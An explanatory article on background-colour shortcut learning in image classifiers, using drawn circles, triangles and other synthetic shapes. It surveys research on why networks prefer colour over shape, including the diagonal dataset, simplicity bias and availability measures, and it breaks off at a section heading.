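# Background-Colour Shortcuts in Image Classifiers Trained on Synthetic Shapes

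## Shapes, background colours and shortcuts

A background-colour shortcut is a fault in an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes. The classifier should identify the object in each picture, but its answers depend on the colour behind the object. The fault arises when particular objects and background colours appear together in the training pictures. The classifier still appears to identify objects correctly in tests as long as the test pictures have the same pairings.

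Background-colour shortcuts are an example of shortcut learning, a term from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They argued that many puzzling failures of neural networks, the programs behind most modern image recognition, occur when a network has learned a rule that works on the standard test but fails when conditions change. A network that recognises cows on grass may miss a cow on a beach. Another network seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan.

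### From pixels to a trained network

A computer stores a colour picture as a grid of pixels. Each pixel has three numbers from 0 to 255, which give the intensities of red, green and blue. Pure yellow is (255, 255, 0) and pure blue is (0, 0, 255). A picture 64 pixels wide and 64 high is therefore a list of 12,288 numbers. The list doesn't indicate which numbers belong to the shape and which to the background.

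A classifier turns this list into one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. A neural network computes the scores through layers of simple arithmetic, using adjustable multipliers called weights. In a convolutional network, the usual design for images, many of the weights sit in small filters. A filter might cover 3 by 3 pixels in all three colours, which makes 27 weights. The network places the filter over one patch of the picture, multiplies each number in the patch by the matching weight, adds up the products and a constant, and records the result in a new grid. It then moves the filter along and repeats. A filter with positive weights for red and green and negative weights for blue gives high values over yellow areas. One with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right gives high values at certain edges. Later layers apply more filters to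 these grids, so they can combine edges into corners and curves.

The weights start out random, and training adjusts them by gradient descent. The course text *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) breaks the procedure into four repeated steps. In the forward pass, the network computes its scores for some training images. A formula called the loss then measures how far the scores are from the correct labels. The backward pass uses calculus to find the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The update then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing w with w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step.

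During training, labels are the classifier's only guidance. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) gives the example of a network trained to separate landbirds from waterbirds. The network receives pictures and labels, but no information about what defines either kind of bird. It can therefore learn any rule that lowers the loss.

Developers hold back some pictures to test whether the rule works on new ones. *Deep Learning and Geometric Deep Learning* (2023), an introduction for mathematicians, describes a typical split as 80% for training, 10% for validation (checks on the model before the final test) and 10% for the final test. A random split makes the test set *in-distribution*, meaning that its images are produced in the same way as the training images. An *out-of-distribution* test set contains images produced in a different way, for instance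 with other background colours.

### A thousand circles and triangles

Suppose someone draws 1,000 training images, 500 of circles and 500 of triangles, and labels each by its shape. Most circles get a yellow background and most triangles a blue one.

| | Yellow background | Blue background |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 475 | 25 |
| Triangle | 25 | 475 |

A *cue* is any property of an image that could be used to predict its label. Shape is the *core feature* here because it defines the label. Background colour is a *shortcut feature* because it predicts the label in these data without defining it. The statistical link between colour and label is a *spurious correlation*, meaning that it holds in the training data but may fail elsewhere. The *match rate* is the share of images whose background has the colour associated with their label, here 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. The other 50 are *conflict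 images*, in which the shape indicates one class and the background the other.

A classifier could label the images by shape alone and be right on all 1,000. It could also use only the background colour, labelling yellow images "circle" and blue images "triangle", and be right on 950. The *predictivity* of a cue is how often it gives the right label in the training data when used alone, so shape has a predictivity of 100% and colour 95%.

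An in-distribution test barely separates the two rules, since the colour rule scores 95% and the shape rule 100%. Shuffling the colours so that half the circles and half the triangles are on yellow lowers the colour rule's score to 50%, the same as guessing. Swapping yellow and blue throughout the original test set lowers both the match rate and the colour rule's score to 5%. The shape rule scores 100% on all three tests. In general, the colour rule's accuracy equals the test set's match rate, and a network that uses both cues usually scores between the two rules.

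Researchers use the same training and test arrangement as for the circles and triangles to study cues other than colour. In one dataset in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026), 95% of the training images showed digits that were either small with thin strokes or tall with thick strokes, and the remaining 5% had the other combinations. The three test sets kept this correlation, balanced it or inverted it.

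At a match rate of 100%, the two cells of conflict images are empty. Every circle is on yellow and every triangle is on blue, so both rules fit every training label and the training data contain no evidence about which rule the maker intended. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) state this formally for drawn images of coloured shapes in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*. The same set of images can serve a colour task or a shape task, depending on the labels, but the perfectly matched subset has the same labels in both tasks. Something other than the labels must therefore make a network settle on one cue. At 95%, the 50 conflict images favour shape, but a large network can also fit them by keeping the colour rule and memorising the exceptions.

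How strong a link a given match rate amounts to depends on the number of classes. With two classes, 50% is no link at all; with ten, the chance level is 10% and 50% is a strong one. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, who study texture, measure the link as the information that the cue carries about the label. For K equally common classes and match rate p, with mismatches spread evenly over the other classes, this is

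I = log₂ K + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ [(1 − p)/(K − 1)] bits.

For the circles and triangles, the formula gives 1 bit at a match rate of 100%, about 0.71 bits at 95% and zero at 50%. For ten classes, it gives about 0.74 bits out of a possible 3.32 at 50%, so match rates from studies with different numbers of classes are not directly comparable.

A trained network's *reliance* on a cue, the extent to which its answers depend on that cue, has to be measured by experiment because this arithmetic can't predict it. Geirhos and colleagues gave an early demonstration with images of stars and moons. In their training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could therefore tell them apart by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A simple network without filters did well on similar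 images but fell to guessing when position no longer matched the label, because it had learned position. Geirhos and colleagues added that a convolutional network's design would have prevented it from taking this shortcut. Such networks do take others, however. Park and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on four shapes whose textures usually matched the label. Its accuracy was 89.4% on in-distribution images and 5.6% on conflict images, where it mostly named the class of the texture.

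### Background colour, object colour, scenery and context

Studies of "colour" or "background" shortcuts often concern different things, and a result on one does not transfer to another without further evidence.

*Background colour* is the plain colour behind an object, such as a circle or triangle. It can change without altering any pixel of the shape. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses a similar cue in its Squares dataset, where each 64 by 64 image shows a small red square at a random place. The background ranges from dark to light, and its brightness, not its hue, is tied to the label.

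*Object colour* is the colour of the shape itself. Scimeca and colleagues drew white, red, green and blue shapes on black. In *DiagViB-6*, Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues (2021) varied the hue of digits on a grey background. A network that relies on colour in such images must get it from the object's pixels, which usually cover less of the picture than the background and also form the shape.

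Scenery is a photographed background, such as grass, water or a street, with colours, textures and often recognisable things in it. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) trained networks on photographs with the object removed. The networks still chose the right one of nine classes in about 40 to 50% of cases, against 11% for guessing. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) cut objects out of photographs and put them on black, white or random noise. Accuracy fell by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points because the models had lost something the scene supplied, but it varied little among the three replacements. This differs from a background-colour shortcut, which requires particular colours to go with particular labels in training.

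A texture or tint can be on the object, behind it or across the whole image. *cFMNIST*, the dataset in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), separates some of these cases. It places items of clothing on small photographs and ties the label to one cue at a time, at match rates of 50, 80 and 95%. The cue is a coloured patch, the type of scene or a tint over the whole image, but never a plain background colour.

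People recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, and a classifier that gives some weight to the surroundings may also be making good use of the evidence. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built artificial data in which the core feature was only 90% predictive and was correlated with the shortcut feature. For such data even the statistically best classifier relies on the shortcut feature to some degree, so they counted only the reliance beyond that optimum as bias. In the circle and triangle example the optimum is zero, because shape already gives the label every time. *Spawrious* (2023), a set of test images for spurious correlations, instead treats a cue as harmful if it is enough to trigger a class when the object is absent. By that standard, a network that labels a yellow rectangle "circle" has clearly failed.

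### What makes a correlation spurious

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link. Machine-learning researchers seldom use this definition. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers and found a causal definition in only 12. They found that 126 papers called a correlation spurious because it fails on new data, 104 because it is irrelevant to the task, 80 because it does harm and 53 because a human would not use it; some papers gave several reasons. Bell and Wang also show why the causal test can mislead. The height of the tide and the brightness of the night are correlated because the moon affects both. Neither causes the other, but moonlight would remain a useful predictor of tides.

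Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, call a correlation spurious if nobody expects it to hold in future as it did in the past. For Steinmann and colleagues, whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. The water behind a bird is spurious when the aim is to name the bird, but relevant when the aim is to name the habitat, in which case the bird is spurious. They also separate links that exist in the world, such as that between waterbirds and water, from links created by data collection. The link between yellow backgrounds and circles was created by data collection, since only the person who drew the images put it there.

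Ye and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, define a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. Steinmann and colleagues object that a correlation can be perfect and still spurious. The circles and triangles support this objection, because at a match rate of 100% the background predicts every training label but is still not what "circle" means. Ye's definition works only if "non-predictive" refers to images outside the training data, and it is then close to the stability test of Arjovsky and colleagues.

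Cases are harder when colour has a real connection to the class. If the labels are "ripe" and "unripe", the colour of a strawberry is a core feature or close to one. If the label is "strawberry", red is good evidence, but a blue strawberry would still be a strawberry. Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, tested networks on photographs in their original colours, in grey and with the colour channels swapped. With ordinary training, the networks were most accurate on the originals and least accurate on the swapped versions, though the margins varied widely between datasets. A later analysis, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), suggests that colour plays a smaller role in networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. For 94.2% of its 1,000 classes, the networks relied more on local shape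 than on colour. Both studies changed colour across the whole picture, so they cannot separate the effect of the object's colour from that of the background's.

Leaf colour is a borderline case of a spurious correlation. Photographs often show maples with autumn leaves and oaks with green ones. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) recoloured five pictures of each tree by hand. Turning the autumn maples green changed a standard network's answer from maple to oak on two of them, and recolouring the oaks changed two answers from oak to maple. Ten pictures prove little about networks in general, but they show that a correlation that really holds in autumn can lead to wrong answers in summer. Whether to call it spurious depends on whether the classifier has to work in summer.

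High accuracy from colour alone does not show whether colour is real information or a shortcut. *Beyond Morphology* (2026) reports up to 89% accuracy in two-way cancer diagnosis from simple colour measurements of tissue images, and treats colour as real diagnostic information. It may well be, but a difference in staining between the laboratories that supplied healthy and diseased samples could produce similar accuracy. Only images without that link between laboratory and diagnosis could distinguish the two explanations. The question is simpler for the circles and triangles, because repainting the background clearly leaves the correct label unchanged.

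### Why researchers draw their images

Drawn images are easy to recolour because the program that makes them sets shape, colour, size and position separately. The experimenter can therefore choose the match rate exactly and leave everything else random. Scimeca and colleagues worked from a set of 2,949,120 images, one for each combination of shape, size, orientation, position and four object colours. Eulig and colleagues' generator controls six properties (position, hue, lightness, scale, shape and texture), which gives 54,000 combinations of categories. It can use some combinations for training and keep others for the test.

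This control makes it possible to measure which cue a network relies on. Suppose that in training small red circles are class 1, medium green squares class 2 and large blue triangles class 3. A small blue square is then class 1 by size, class 2 by shape and class 3 by colour, so the network's answers over many such images show which cue it follows. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) applies the same idea with fewer images. Six properties with two settings each have 64 combinations, but a well-chosen subset of, for example, 16 can be enough to estimate how much each property on its own contributes to the network's errors, if the properties do not interact too strongly.

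Changing the background independently of the object is harder in photographs than in synthetic images. Xiao and colleagues had to separate objects from backgrounds with bounding boxes and an automatic cutting tool, and Bersch and colleagues needed human supervision to fill the holes that the objects left. Because cutting and pasting can itself lower accuracy, Xiao and colleagues compared objects on new backgrounds from the same class with objects on backgrounds from random classes, with both sets processed in the same way. A drawing program can render the same triangle on yellow and on blue without changing any of the triangle's pixels, so there is no hole to fill.

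Using synthetic images sacrifices realism. Eulig and colleagues concede that success on their images does not show that a network will perform well on real photographs, and they regard such tests as necessary but not sufficient.

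## Which cue a network picks when colour and shape predict the label equally well

At a match rate of 100%, colour and shape predict the label equally well, so which cue a trained network relies on depends on its design, the training procedure and how the two cues appear in the pixels. Researchers call it a preference when networks trained on such data repeatedly rely on the same cue. The main experiments on preferences varied the object's colour and kept the background fixed, so their results apply to background colour only by analogy.

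### The diagonal dataset

Scimeca and colleagues designed a training set in which every cue predicts the label perfectly. Three shapes and three colours make a grid of nine combinations, and the training images come only from its diagonal, hence the name *diagonal dataset*.

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | class 1 | | |
| Ellipse | | class 2 | |
| Triangle | | | class 3 |

Testing the network on images from the six empty cells, which it never sees in training, shows which cue it follows. A green square, for example, belongs to class 2 by colour and to class 1 by shape. Each additional cue adds a dimension to the grid. Four cues with three values each give 81 cells, and the training images occupy three of them.

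To turn the answers into a score, Scimeca and colleagues label every image in the whole grid by one cue at a time and count how often the network's answer agrees. The result is the network's *unbiased accuracy* for that cue:

acc_k(f) = (1/Lⁿ) Σ Pr[f(X) = i_k]

Here f is the network, L the number of classes, n the number of cues and i_k the value of cue k in a cell. The sum runs over all Lⁿ cells, and Pr is the probability that the network outputs i_k for an image X from that cell.

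Scimeca and colleagues prove that a network has an unbiased accuracy of 1 for a cue only if its answer follows that cue in every cell, and that it then scores exactly 1/L on every other cue, where L is the number of classes. In the grid above, a network that answers by colour matches the colour label in all nine cells but matches the shape label only in the three diagonal cells, where colour and shape indicate the same class. A network that ignores shape therefore scores 33.3% on shape. With two classes, circles and triangles, it would score 50%.

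The same counting limits how far a network can rely on two cues at once. Its answer can match the shape only in the 1/L of the grid where shape and colour agree, or where the answer differs from the colour. If its unbiased accuracy for colour is c, its accuracy for shape is at most 1/L + (1 − c). With three classes and 90% accuracy on colour, accuracy on shape can't exceed 43.3%, so even a small rise above 33.3% may matter.

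The method detects reliance only on cues that the experimenter has labelled. Scimeca and colleagues also tried it on photographs of faces, with age, gender and ethnicity as the cues. Their networks classified new diagonal faces perfectly, but none of the three cues fully explained this. The researchers suspected that the networks were using another cue that nobody had labelled. Unlabelled cues are less of a risk in drawn images because the program that draws them can randomise every property that isn't under study.

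### Colour against shape, size and orientation

Scimeca and colleagues took their drawn images from dSprites, a public collection of simple shapes, and added the colours. In their results, colour always refers to the colour of the object, which appears on a black background. They used three classes, made colour, shape, size and orientation all match the label, and let position vary at random.

In 2021, researchers trained three kinds of network, each ten times from different random starting weights. The first was a plain feedforward network with five hidden layers, in which every unit takes input from all the units in the previous layer. The second was ResNet20, a 20-layer convolutional network with connections that let signals skip some layers. The third was a vision transformer, which divides the image into square patches and computes how they relate to one another.

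Unbiased accuracy for colour was near 100% in all three networks. In the feedforward network and the vision transformer, it was 33.3% for the other three cues, the score for a cue the network does not use. ResNet20, however, also picked up size, shape and orientation, in that order. The results varied little between runs.

Scimeca and colleagues then removed colour as a predictive cue, so that only shape, size and orientation matched the label. The remaining cues kept the same order, with size now dominant. Someone who randomises the colours of circles and triangles could therefore still end up with a classifier that sorts them by size.

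The agreement between three such different designs suggests that the preference has much to do with the cues themselves. But all three learned from the same drawings, which used a few strongly distinct colours. The preference for colour over shape might have been weaker if the colours had been three similar shades of red. *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (2023) reused the same four cues and three classes, so it has the same limitation.

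### What happens to the losing cue

A network whose answers ignore shape might still represent shape in its layers. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested for this in *What shapes feature representations?*, using their Trifeature dataset. It has ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, with 100 versions of each combination at random positions and angles. The colour again belongs to the object. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on sets of 4,900 images with seven classes.

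To decode colour, shape or texture, they froze a network, recorded the values in one of its upper layers for many images, and trained a simple linear classifier to predict the feature from those values. High accuracy means the layer holds the information in an easily readable form.

Much of colour's advantage over shape was present before any training. In networks with random weights, colour was the easiest cue to decode, followed by shape and then texture. Colour was perfectly decodable from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. A random filter responds differently to red and blue areas, so colour plausibly survives many layers of random weights better than an outline does.

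Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks on images in which two cues matched the label perfectly and the third was random. One of the two predictive cues always became much easier to decode than the other. Colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier than texture, the same order as in the untrained networks. Training sometimes made the other cue harder to decode than it had been with random weights, even though that cue also matched the label perfectly. In AlexNet, this happened to shape in two of the three tested layers after training on images in which colour and shape both predicted the label.

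This finding matters for attempts to repair a shortcut by retraining only the last layer, since that layer can use only information that the earlier layers still carry. However, shape could still be decoded to some extent.

The Trifeature results show which cue a network represents but not which one determines its output, because information can be decoded from a layer without affecting the answer. Hermann and Lampinen measured reliance in a separate experiment that used strings of 32 ones and zeros instead of images. A single linear layer could extract the easy cue in the first half of the string, while the hard cue in the second half required comparing digits with one another. The hard cue had a predictivity of 90%, yet the network relied more on the easy cue once that cue's predictivity reached 80%, so ease can outweigh a moderate disadvantage in predictivity.

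NeurIPS published four reviews of *What shapes feature representations?* (2020). One reviewer thought the experiments proved little, because the outcome was predictable from the difficulty of the three tasks and nobody had compared cues of equal difficulty. Recognising a colour needs only pixel values, while a shape needs some tolerance of rotation and position, and a texture needs statistics over an area. Another reviewer replied that ease of learning was what the paper was studying. Both points seem fair. The ranking holds for anyone who draws such images, but it doesn't show which property makes colour easy to learn. A third reviewer suggested spatial frequency, which is roughly the fineness of the detail that carries a cue. Blurring a picture destroys texture and damages shape but leaves colour mostly intact.

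The fourth reviewer worried that networks had relied more on shape than on texture, whereas studies of photographs had found that networks relied on texture. In 2025, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* made this conflict less clear by reporting that networks for everyday photographs depended most on local shape. Those networks lost almost all their accuracy when only colour remained in the photographs. This does not necessarily contradict the results from drawn images, because colour alone predicts the class of an everyday photograph poorly but predicts the class perfectly in the diagonal dataset. Networks for medical images, where colour is often informative, depended on it more.

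### A contest between two black-and-white cues

Networks can also prefer one cue over another in images without colour. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (Wolnitza and Dellen, 2019) used black-and-white images of 30 by 30 pixels with two cues. The low-level cue was a scatter of dots, either spread evenly or gathered in the centre or the corners. The high-level cue was a code of three small symbols, such as two plus signs and one cross. Each cue took up exactly 27 pixels, so neither had an advantage in area.

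Fully connected networks could learn either cue by itself. Trained on symbols alone, a network with one hidden layer of 100 units labelled every test image correctly. Trained on dots alone, it reached 99.25%, because random scatters occasionally resemble each other. Trained with both cues, the network scored 96.17% on images with only dots but 33.26%, about chance level, on images with only symbols.

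An image with only symbols differs from the training images in more than one way, so the low score could partly reflect the unfamiliar input. A second test makes this less likely. Wolnitza and Dellen gave 23% of the test images a dot pattern from the wrong class and kept every symbol correct. The network's accuracy was 75.61%, close to the 77% of images whose dots were still right, so it had relied on the dots even when they contradicted the symbols.

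Networks needed about 95 passes through the training data to learn the dots and about 849 to learn the symbols. Wolnitza and Dellen suggest that training arrives at the solution it can reach in fewer steps. When they also put the 23% of wrong patterns into the training images, the network learned both cues, scoring 85.01% on symbols and 77.38% on dots.

### Simplicity as an explanation

One way to measure how easy a cue is to learn is by how quickly a network learns it. Scimeca and colleagues wanted a measure that did not depend on observing training, so they used Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, whereas the results of a million coin tosses usually need a program about as long as the list of results. By extension,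 the complexity of a cue is that of the simplest function that predicts the cue's labels from the images with almost no errors.

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Scimeca and colleagues used network size as a stand-in. They varied the number of filters per layer in ResNet20 and looked for the smallest version that could learn a given cue with less than 1% error on the training images. The smallest network that learned colour had 1,200 parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape. For orientation, even about 273,000 parameters were not enough.

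To get from complexity to preference, they relied on a result about random weights. If someone fills a network with random weights, the network computes some function f, and the probability of getting that particular function obeys approximately

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is an estimate of the function's complexity and a and b are constants that do not depend on f, with a greater than zero. Each extra unit of complexity lowers the ceiling on the probability by the same factor. If a were 1, a function that took ten more bits to describe would have a ceiling 1,024 times lower.

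The argument is that more settings of the weights produce the colour rule than the shape rule, because the colour rule is simpler. Training starts at random weights and searches among the possible settings, so it would be more likely to reach a solution that uses colour.

The second step is weaker than it looks because the formula only sets an upper limit on how common a function can be, so a simple function could still be rare. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), the source of the formula, states that the underlying theory gives the form a bias towards simple functions will take if there is one, but does not prove that a given kind of network has that bias. The paper argues that neural networks meet the conditions for it.

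Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested this on a problem small enough to examine closely. Their networks took seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and answered yes or no. There are 128 possible inputs, and so 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. In 100 million random draws, simple functions were individually far more probable than complex ones. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each bit of complexity, and in their standard networks the two effects nearly cancelled, so a random network was about equally likely to have any level of complexity.

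This leaves a gap in the explanation of colour preference. The bound can compare one exact colour rule with one exact shape rule, but Scimeca and colleagues need a claim about all the networks that mostly follow colour and all those that mostly follow shape. The bound does not give the sizes of these two groups.

### Measuring the solutions directly

Scimeca and colleagues also tried to estimate the size of these groups by experiment. Each possible setting of a network's weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. A point is a solution if a network with those weights labels the diagonal dataset correctly. The solutions that follow colour and those that follow shape do not overlap, because no network can give both answers to a green square.

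Their first test measured the width of each cue's *basin of attraction*, the region of weight space from which training leads to a solution that relies on that cue. To get a network that followed shape, for example, they trained a ResNet20 on the full grid with shape labels. They then added a random change of a chosen size to its weights, trained it again for 50 epochs (passes through the data), and checked which cue it followed. A cue has a wider basin if the network still follows it after larger changes.

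Networks that began with colour returned to it even after large changes, while those that began with another cue moved towards colour as the changes grew. The basin widths mostly matched ResNet20's order of preference, but size and shape were in the opposite order.

| Cue | Parameters needed | Preference rank in ResNet20 | Basin rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Size | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
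| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | over 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

In the other test, Scimeca and colleagues took one network that followed colour and one that followed orientation, and searched for a curve between them along which the loss on the diagonal dataset stayed near zero. Every point on this curve is a network that classifies the training images correctly. The networks followed colour until close to the orientation end, where the preferred cue usually changed quickly, and few networks mixed the two cues.

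Both tests fit the idea that colour solutions are more abundant, but neither measures abundance directly. A curve samples very little of such a high-dimensional space, and a long stretch of it need not pass through a large region. The orientation end of the curve may also be a poor reference point, because none of the networks in the complexity test learned orientation to within 1% error. The basin test is better evidence because it resembles training. It shows that colour is hard to dislodge once learned and that other cues are easier to lose.

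### How far the parameter counts can be trusted

For ResNet20, the order of the cues by parameter count exactly matches their order by preference, but with only four cues, a random ordering would also match one time in 24.

The number of parameters needed for each cue also depends on the network's design. A convolutional network can detect a triangle's corner at any position with one set of weights. A fully connected network has separate weights for each position, so it would probably need many more parameters for shape, while the number needed for colour might rise by a different factor. Scimeca and colleagues measured complexity only in versions of ResNet20 but used it to explain the preferences of all three designs.

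A complexity ranking also does not predict how strongly the first cue will dominate. Size is only about four times as complex as colour by this measure, yet the feedforward network and the vision transformer made no detectable use of it, while ResNet20 did. Something about a network's design must also affect the outcome, and later experiments have identified one such factor.

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) found that whether networks with random weights favoured simple functions depended on components such as the activation function, the formula each unit applies to its total input. ReLU, the usual choice, replaces negative values with zero and keeps positive ones. Networks with ReLU favoured simple functions at every depth and weight size tested. With other activation functions, such as a sine wave, larger weights made complex functions more common.

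They then placed handwritten digits next to a uniform band of colour. The network had to output a number proportional both to the digit and to the intensity of the colour, so either cue was enough. Multiplying the inputs to the activation function by a constant changed how well the networks learned each cue. With a small constant, the networks learned the colour more easily. With a medium one they did best on the digit, and with a large one they became worse at the digit again. The coloured pixels lie outside the object, so this cue is somewhat closer to a background colour than the one Scimeca and colleagues used, though the band is beside the digit and not behind it.

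A year later, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used an algorithm to design the activation function. Their training images were collages of two tiles, a handwritten digit and a small photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and both tiles predicted the label. Standard ReLU networks relied entirely on the digit, and when only the photograph was informative, they scored no better than the 10% expected from guessing. The same kind of network relied more on the photograph when it used an activation function designed for that purpose, but it came to rely mainly on the digit if training continued for long enough.

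In similar work, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) kept the activation function and changed the training procedure. He trained networks in successive rounds with a method meant to extract more information from the same data. The middle layers of networks from late rounds held substantially more information about the CIFAR photographs than those of networks from early rounds. However, groups of networks trained this way classified unfamiliar kinds of images no better than ordinary groups that differed only in their random starting weights.

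These experiments are evidence against treating the preference for colour over shape as a fixed property of the cues. However, they used digits and photographs, so they don't show that this preference can be reversed in the same way.

### Simplicity measured in data

The most precise recent test of the simplicity explanation, *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026), measures simplicity in bits instead of parameters. In its setup, a sender transmits the labels of N images in as few bits as possible. The sender first describes a rule for predicting labels, which takes a fixed C bits, and then corrects the rule's uncertainty on each image, which takes d bits on average. The total is C + N·d bits. If a network behaves like an efficient sender, it should rely on whichever cue gives the smaller total.

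With few images the fixed cost dominates, which favours a simple colour rule. With many images the corrections dominate, which favours the more accurate rule. The change from colour to shape should come at

N* = (C_shape − C_colour) / (d_colour − d_shape).

When colour matches the label for 95% of the circles and triangles, knowing the colour leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the label per image, and knowing the shape leaves none. If the shape rule took 1,000 more bits to describe than the colour rule, a figure chosen only for illustration, the switch from colour to shape would come at about 3,500 images.

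At a match rate of 100%, the denominator is zero. Both rules predict every label, so the shape rule has no gain in accuracy to offset its extra complexity. On this theory, a larger diagonal dataset would not move a network from colour to shape.

Marty and colleagues tested the formula by training networks to tell handwritten digits below 5 from those above it. The digit's colour was linked to the label but usually predicted it less well than shape did. To estimate the fixed number of bits needed to learn a cue, they trained networks on growing amounts of data in which only that cue was informative, and added up the networks' excess errors, in bits, until they had mastered it. The networks shifted from relying on colour to relying on shape as the training set grew. Across all settings, including some with a watermark as a competing cue, the predicted and observed points of change had a correlation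 of 0.976. However, the networks changed gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden switch.

This approach defines a simple cue as one that a network can learn from few images, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. It avoids circularity because Marty and colleagues measured how many images a network needed to learn each cue on its own, then used those measurements to predict what happened when the cues competed. It is still unclear why networks need few images to learn colour. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proposes a measure of simplicity that can be calculated from the images alone, the largest eigenvalue of the shortcut feature's covariance. This is how much the feature's pixel values vary along the direction in which they vary most. For a patch of pixels that all change colour together, it grows with the size of the patch.

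## Why a large, uniform background is easy to learn from

In a 64 by 64 pixel image with a 16 by 16 square in the middle, the square covers 256 pixels and the background covers the other 3,840. The distance between two images is the square root of the summed squared differences between their pixels. If every pixel that changes moves by the same distance d, recolouring the background moves the image by √3840 × d, or about 62d. Replacing the square with a centred circle of equal area changes only about 46 pixels, at the square's four corners and in the four slivers where the circle extends past the square's sides, so the image moves by about 6.8d. Recolouring the background therefore moves the image about nine times as far as changing the shape.

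The ratio depends on the drawing and the colours. A 32 by 32 square leaves 3,072 background pixels, and the two distances become about 55d and 13.6d, a ratio of about four. For the two changes to move the original image equally far, the difference between the two background colours would have to be one ninth of the difference between the object's colour and its background.

Distance matters because of how gradient descent adjusts weights. Suppose a classifier is just a weighted sum of all pixels, with weights starting at zero and pixel values measured from the average image. The first step changes each weight in proportion to how strongly its pixel varies with the label. The 3,840 background pixels all vary together, so their effects on the output add up. After this step, changing the background alters the output in proportion to the squared distance, 3,840d², while changing the shape alters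 it in proportion to 46d². Colour therefore starts with an 83-fold advantage if it always matches the label, and about a 75-fold advantage if it matches 95% of the time.

The background colour's advantage grows if the object appears at random positions. The pixels that distinguish a square from a circle then vary between images, so their effects on any single weight largely cancel out, while the background colour stays in almost the same pixels. A convolutional network is less affected by the object's position, but a filter for yellow still gives a high value at nearly every position in a yellow background, while a filter for corners does so at only a few positions.

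### Predictivity and availability

According to the simplicity explanation, networks prefer colour because using it requires only a short rule. Pixel distance is a different property from rule length, and Hermann and colleagues designed their 2023 experiments to vary it separately from predictivity. They use *availability* for whatever makes a network more likely to use a feature than the feature's predictivity alone would justify.

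Their artificial data begin with a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut feature and z_c for the core feature. Each number follows a bell curve with variance 1, centred on yμ_s or yμ_c. The sign of the number is the best guess at the label from that feature alone, so its predictivity ρ is the probability that the sign is right:

ρ = ½ [1 + erf(μ/√2)]

Here erf is the error function, which is used to compute areas under the bell curve. A mean μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%, and a mean of 1.04 gives 85%.

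The network never receives the two numbers directly. Its input is a list of 100 values,

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. The amplification factor α determines how far a feature moves the input, so the ratio α_s/α_c gives the relative availability of the shortcut feature. Raising it leaves both predictivities unchanged. By analogy, background colour in the 64 by 64 drawing has an amplification about nine times that of shape.

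Hermann and colleagues also varied *nesting* by passing a feature through one or more layers of a random network before adding it to the input. A classifier then had to undo those layers to recover the feature. A background colour has almost no nesting, since a classifier can read it from one corner pixel, whereas a shape depends on the arrangement of many pixels.

To measure reliance, they tested each trained network on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c and compared its answers with the sign of each feature:

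reliance = (2/n) ( |Σ ŷ sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ sign(z_c)| )

The sums run over the n combinations, and ŷ is the answer, coded as 0 or 1. A classifier that follows only the shortcut feature scores +1, and one that follows only the core feature scores −1. The *shortcut bias* is the difference from the best possible classifier:

bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

In these correlated data, the core feature has a predictivity of 90% and the shortcut feature has a predictivity of 85%. The optimal classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut.

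### When availability and predictivity conflict

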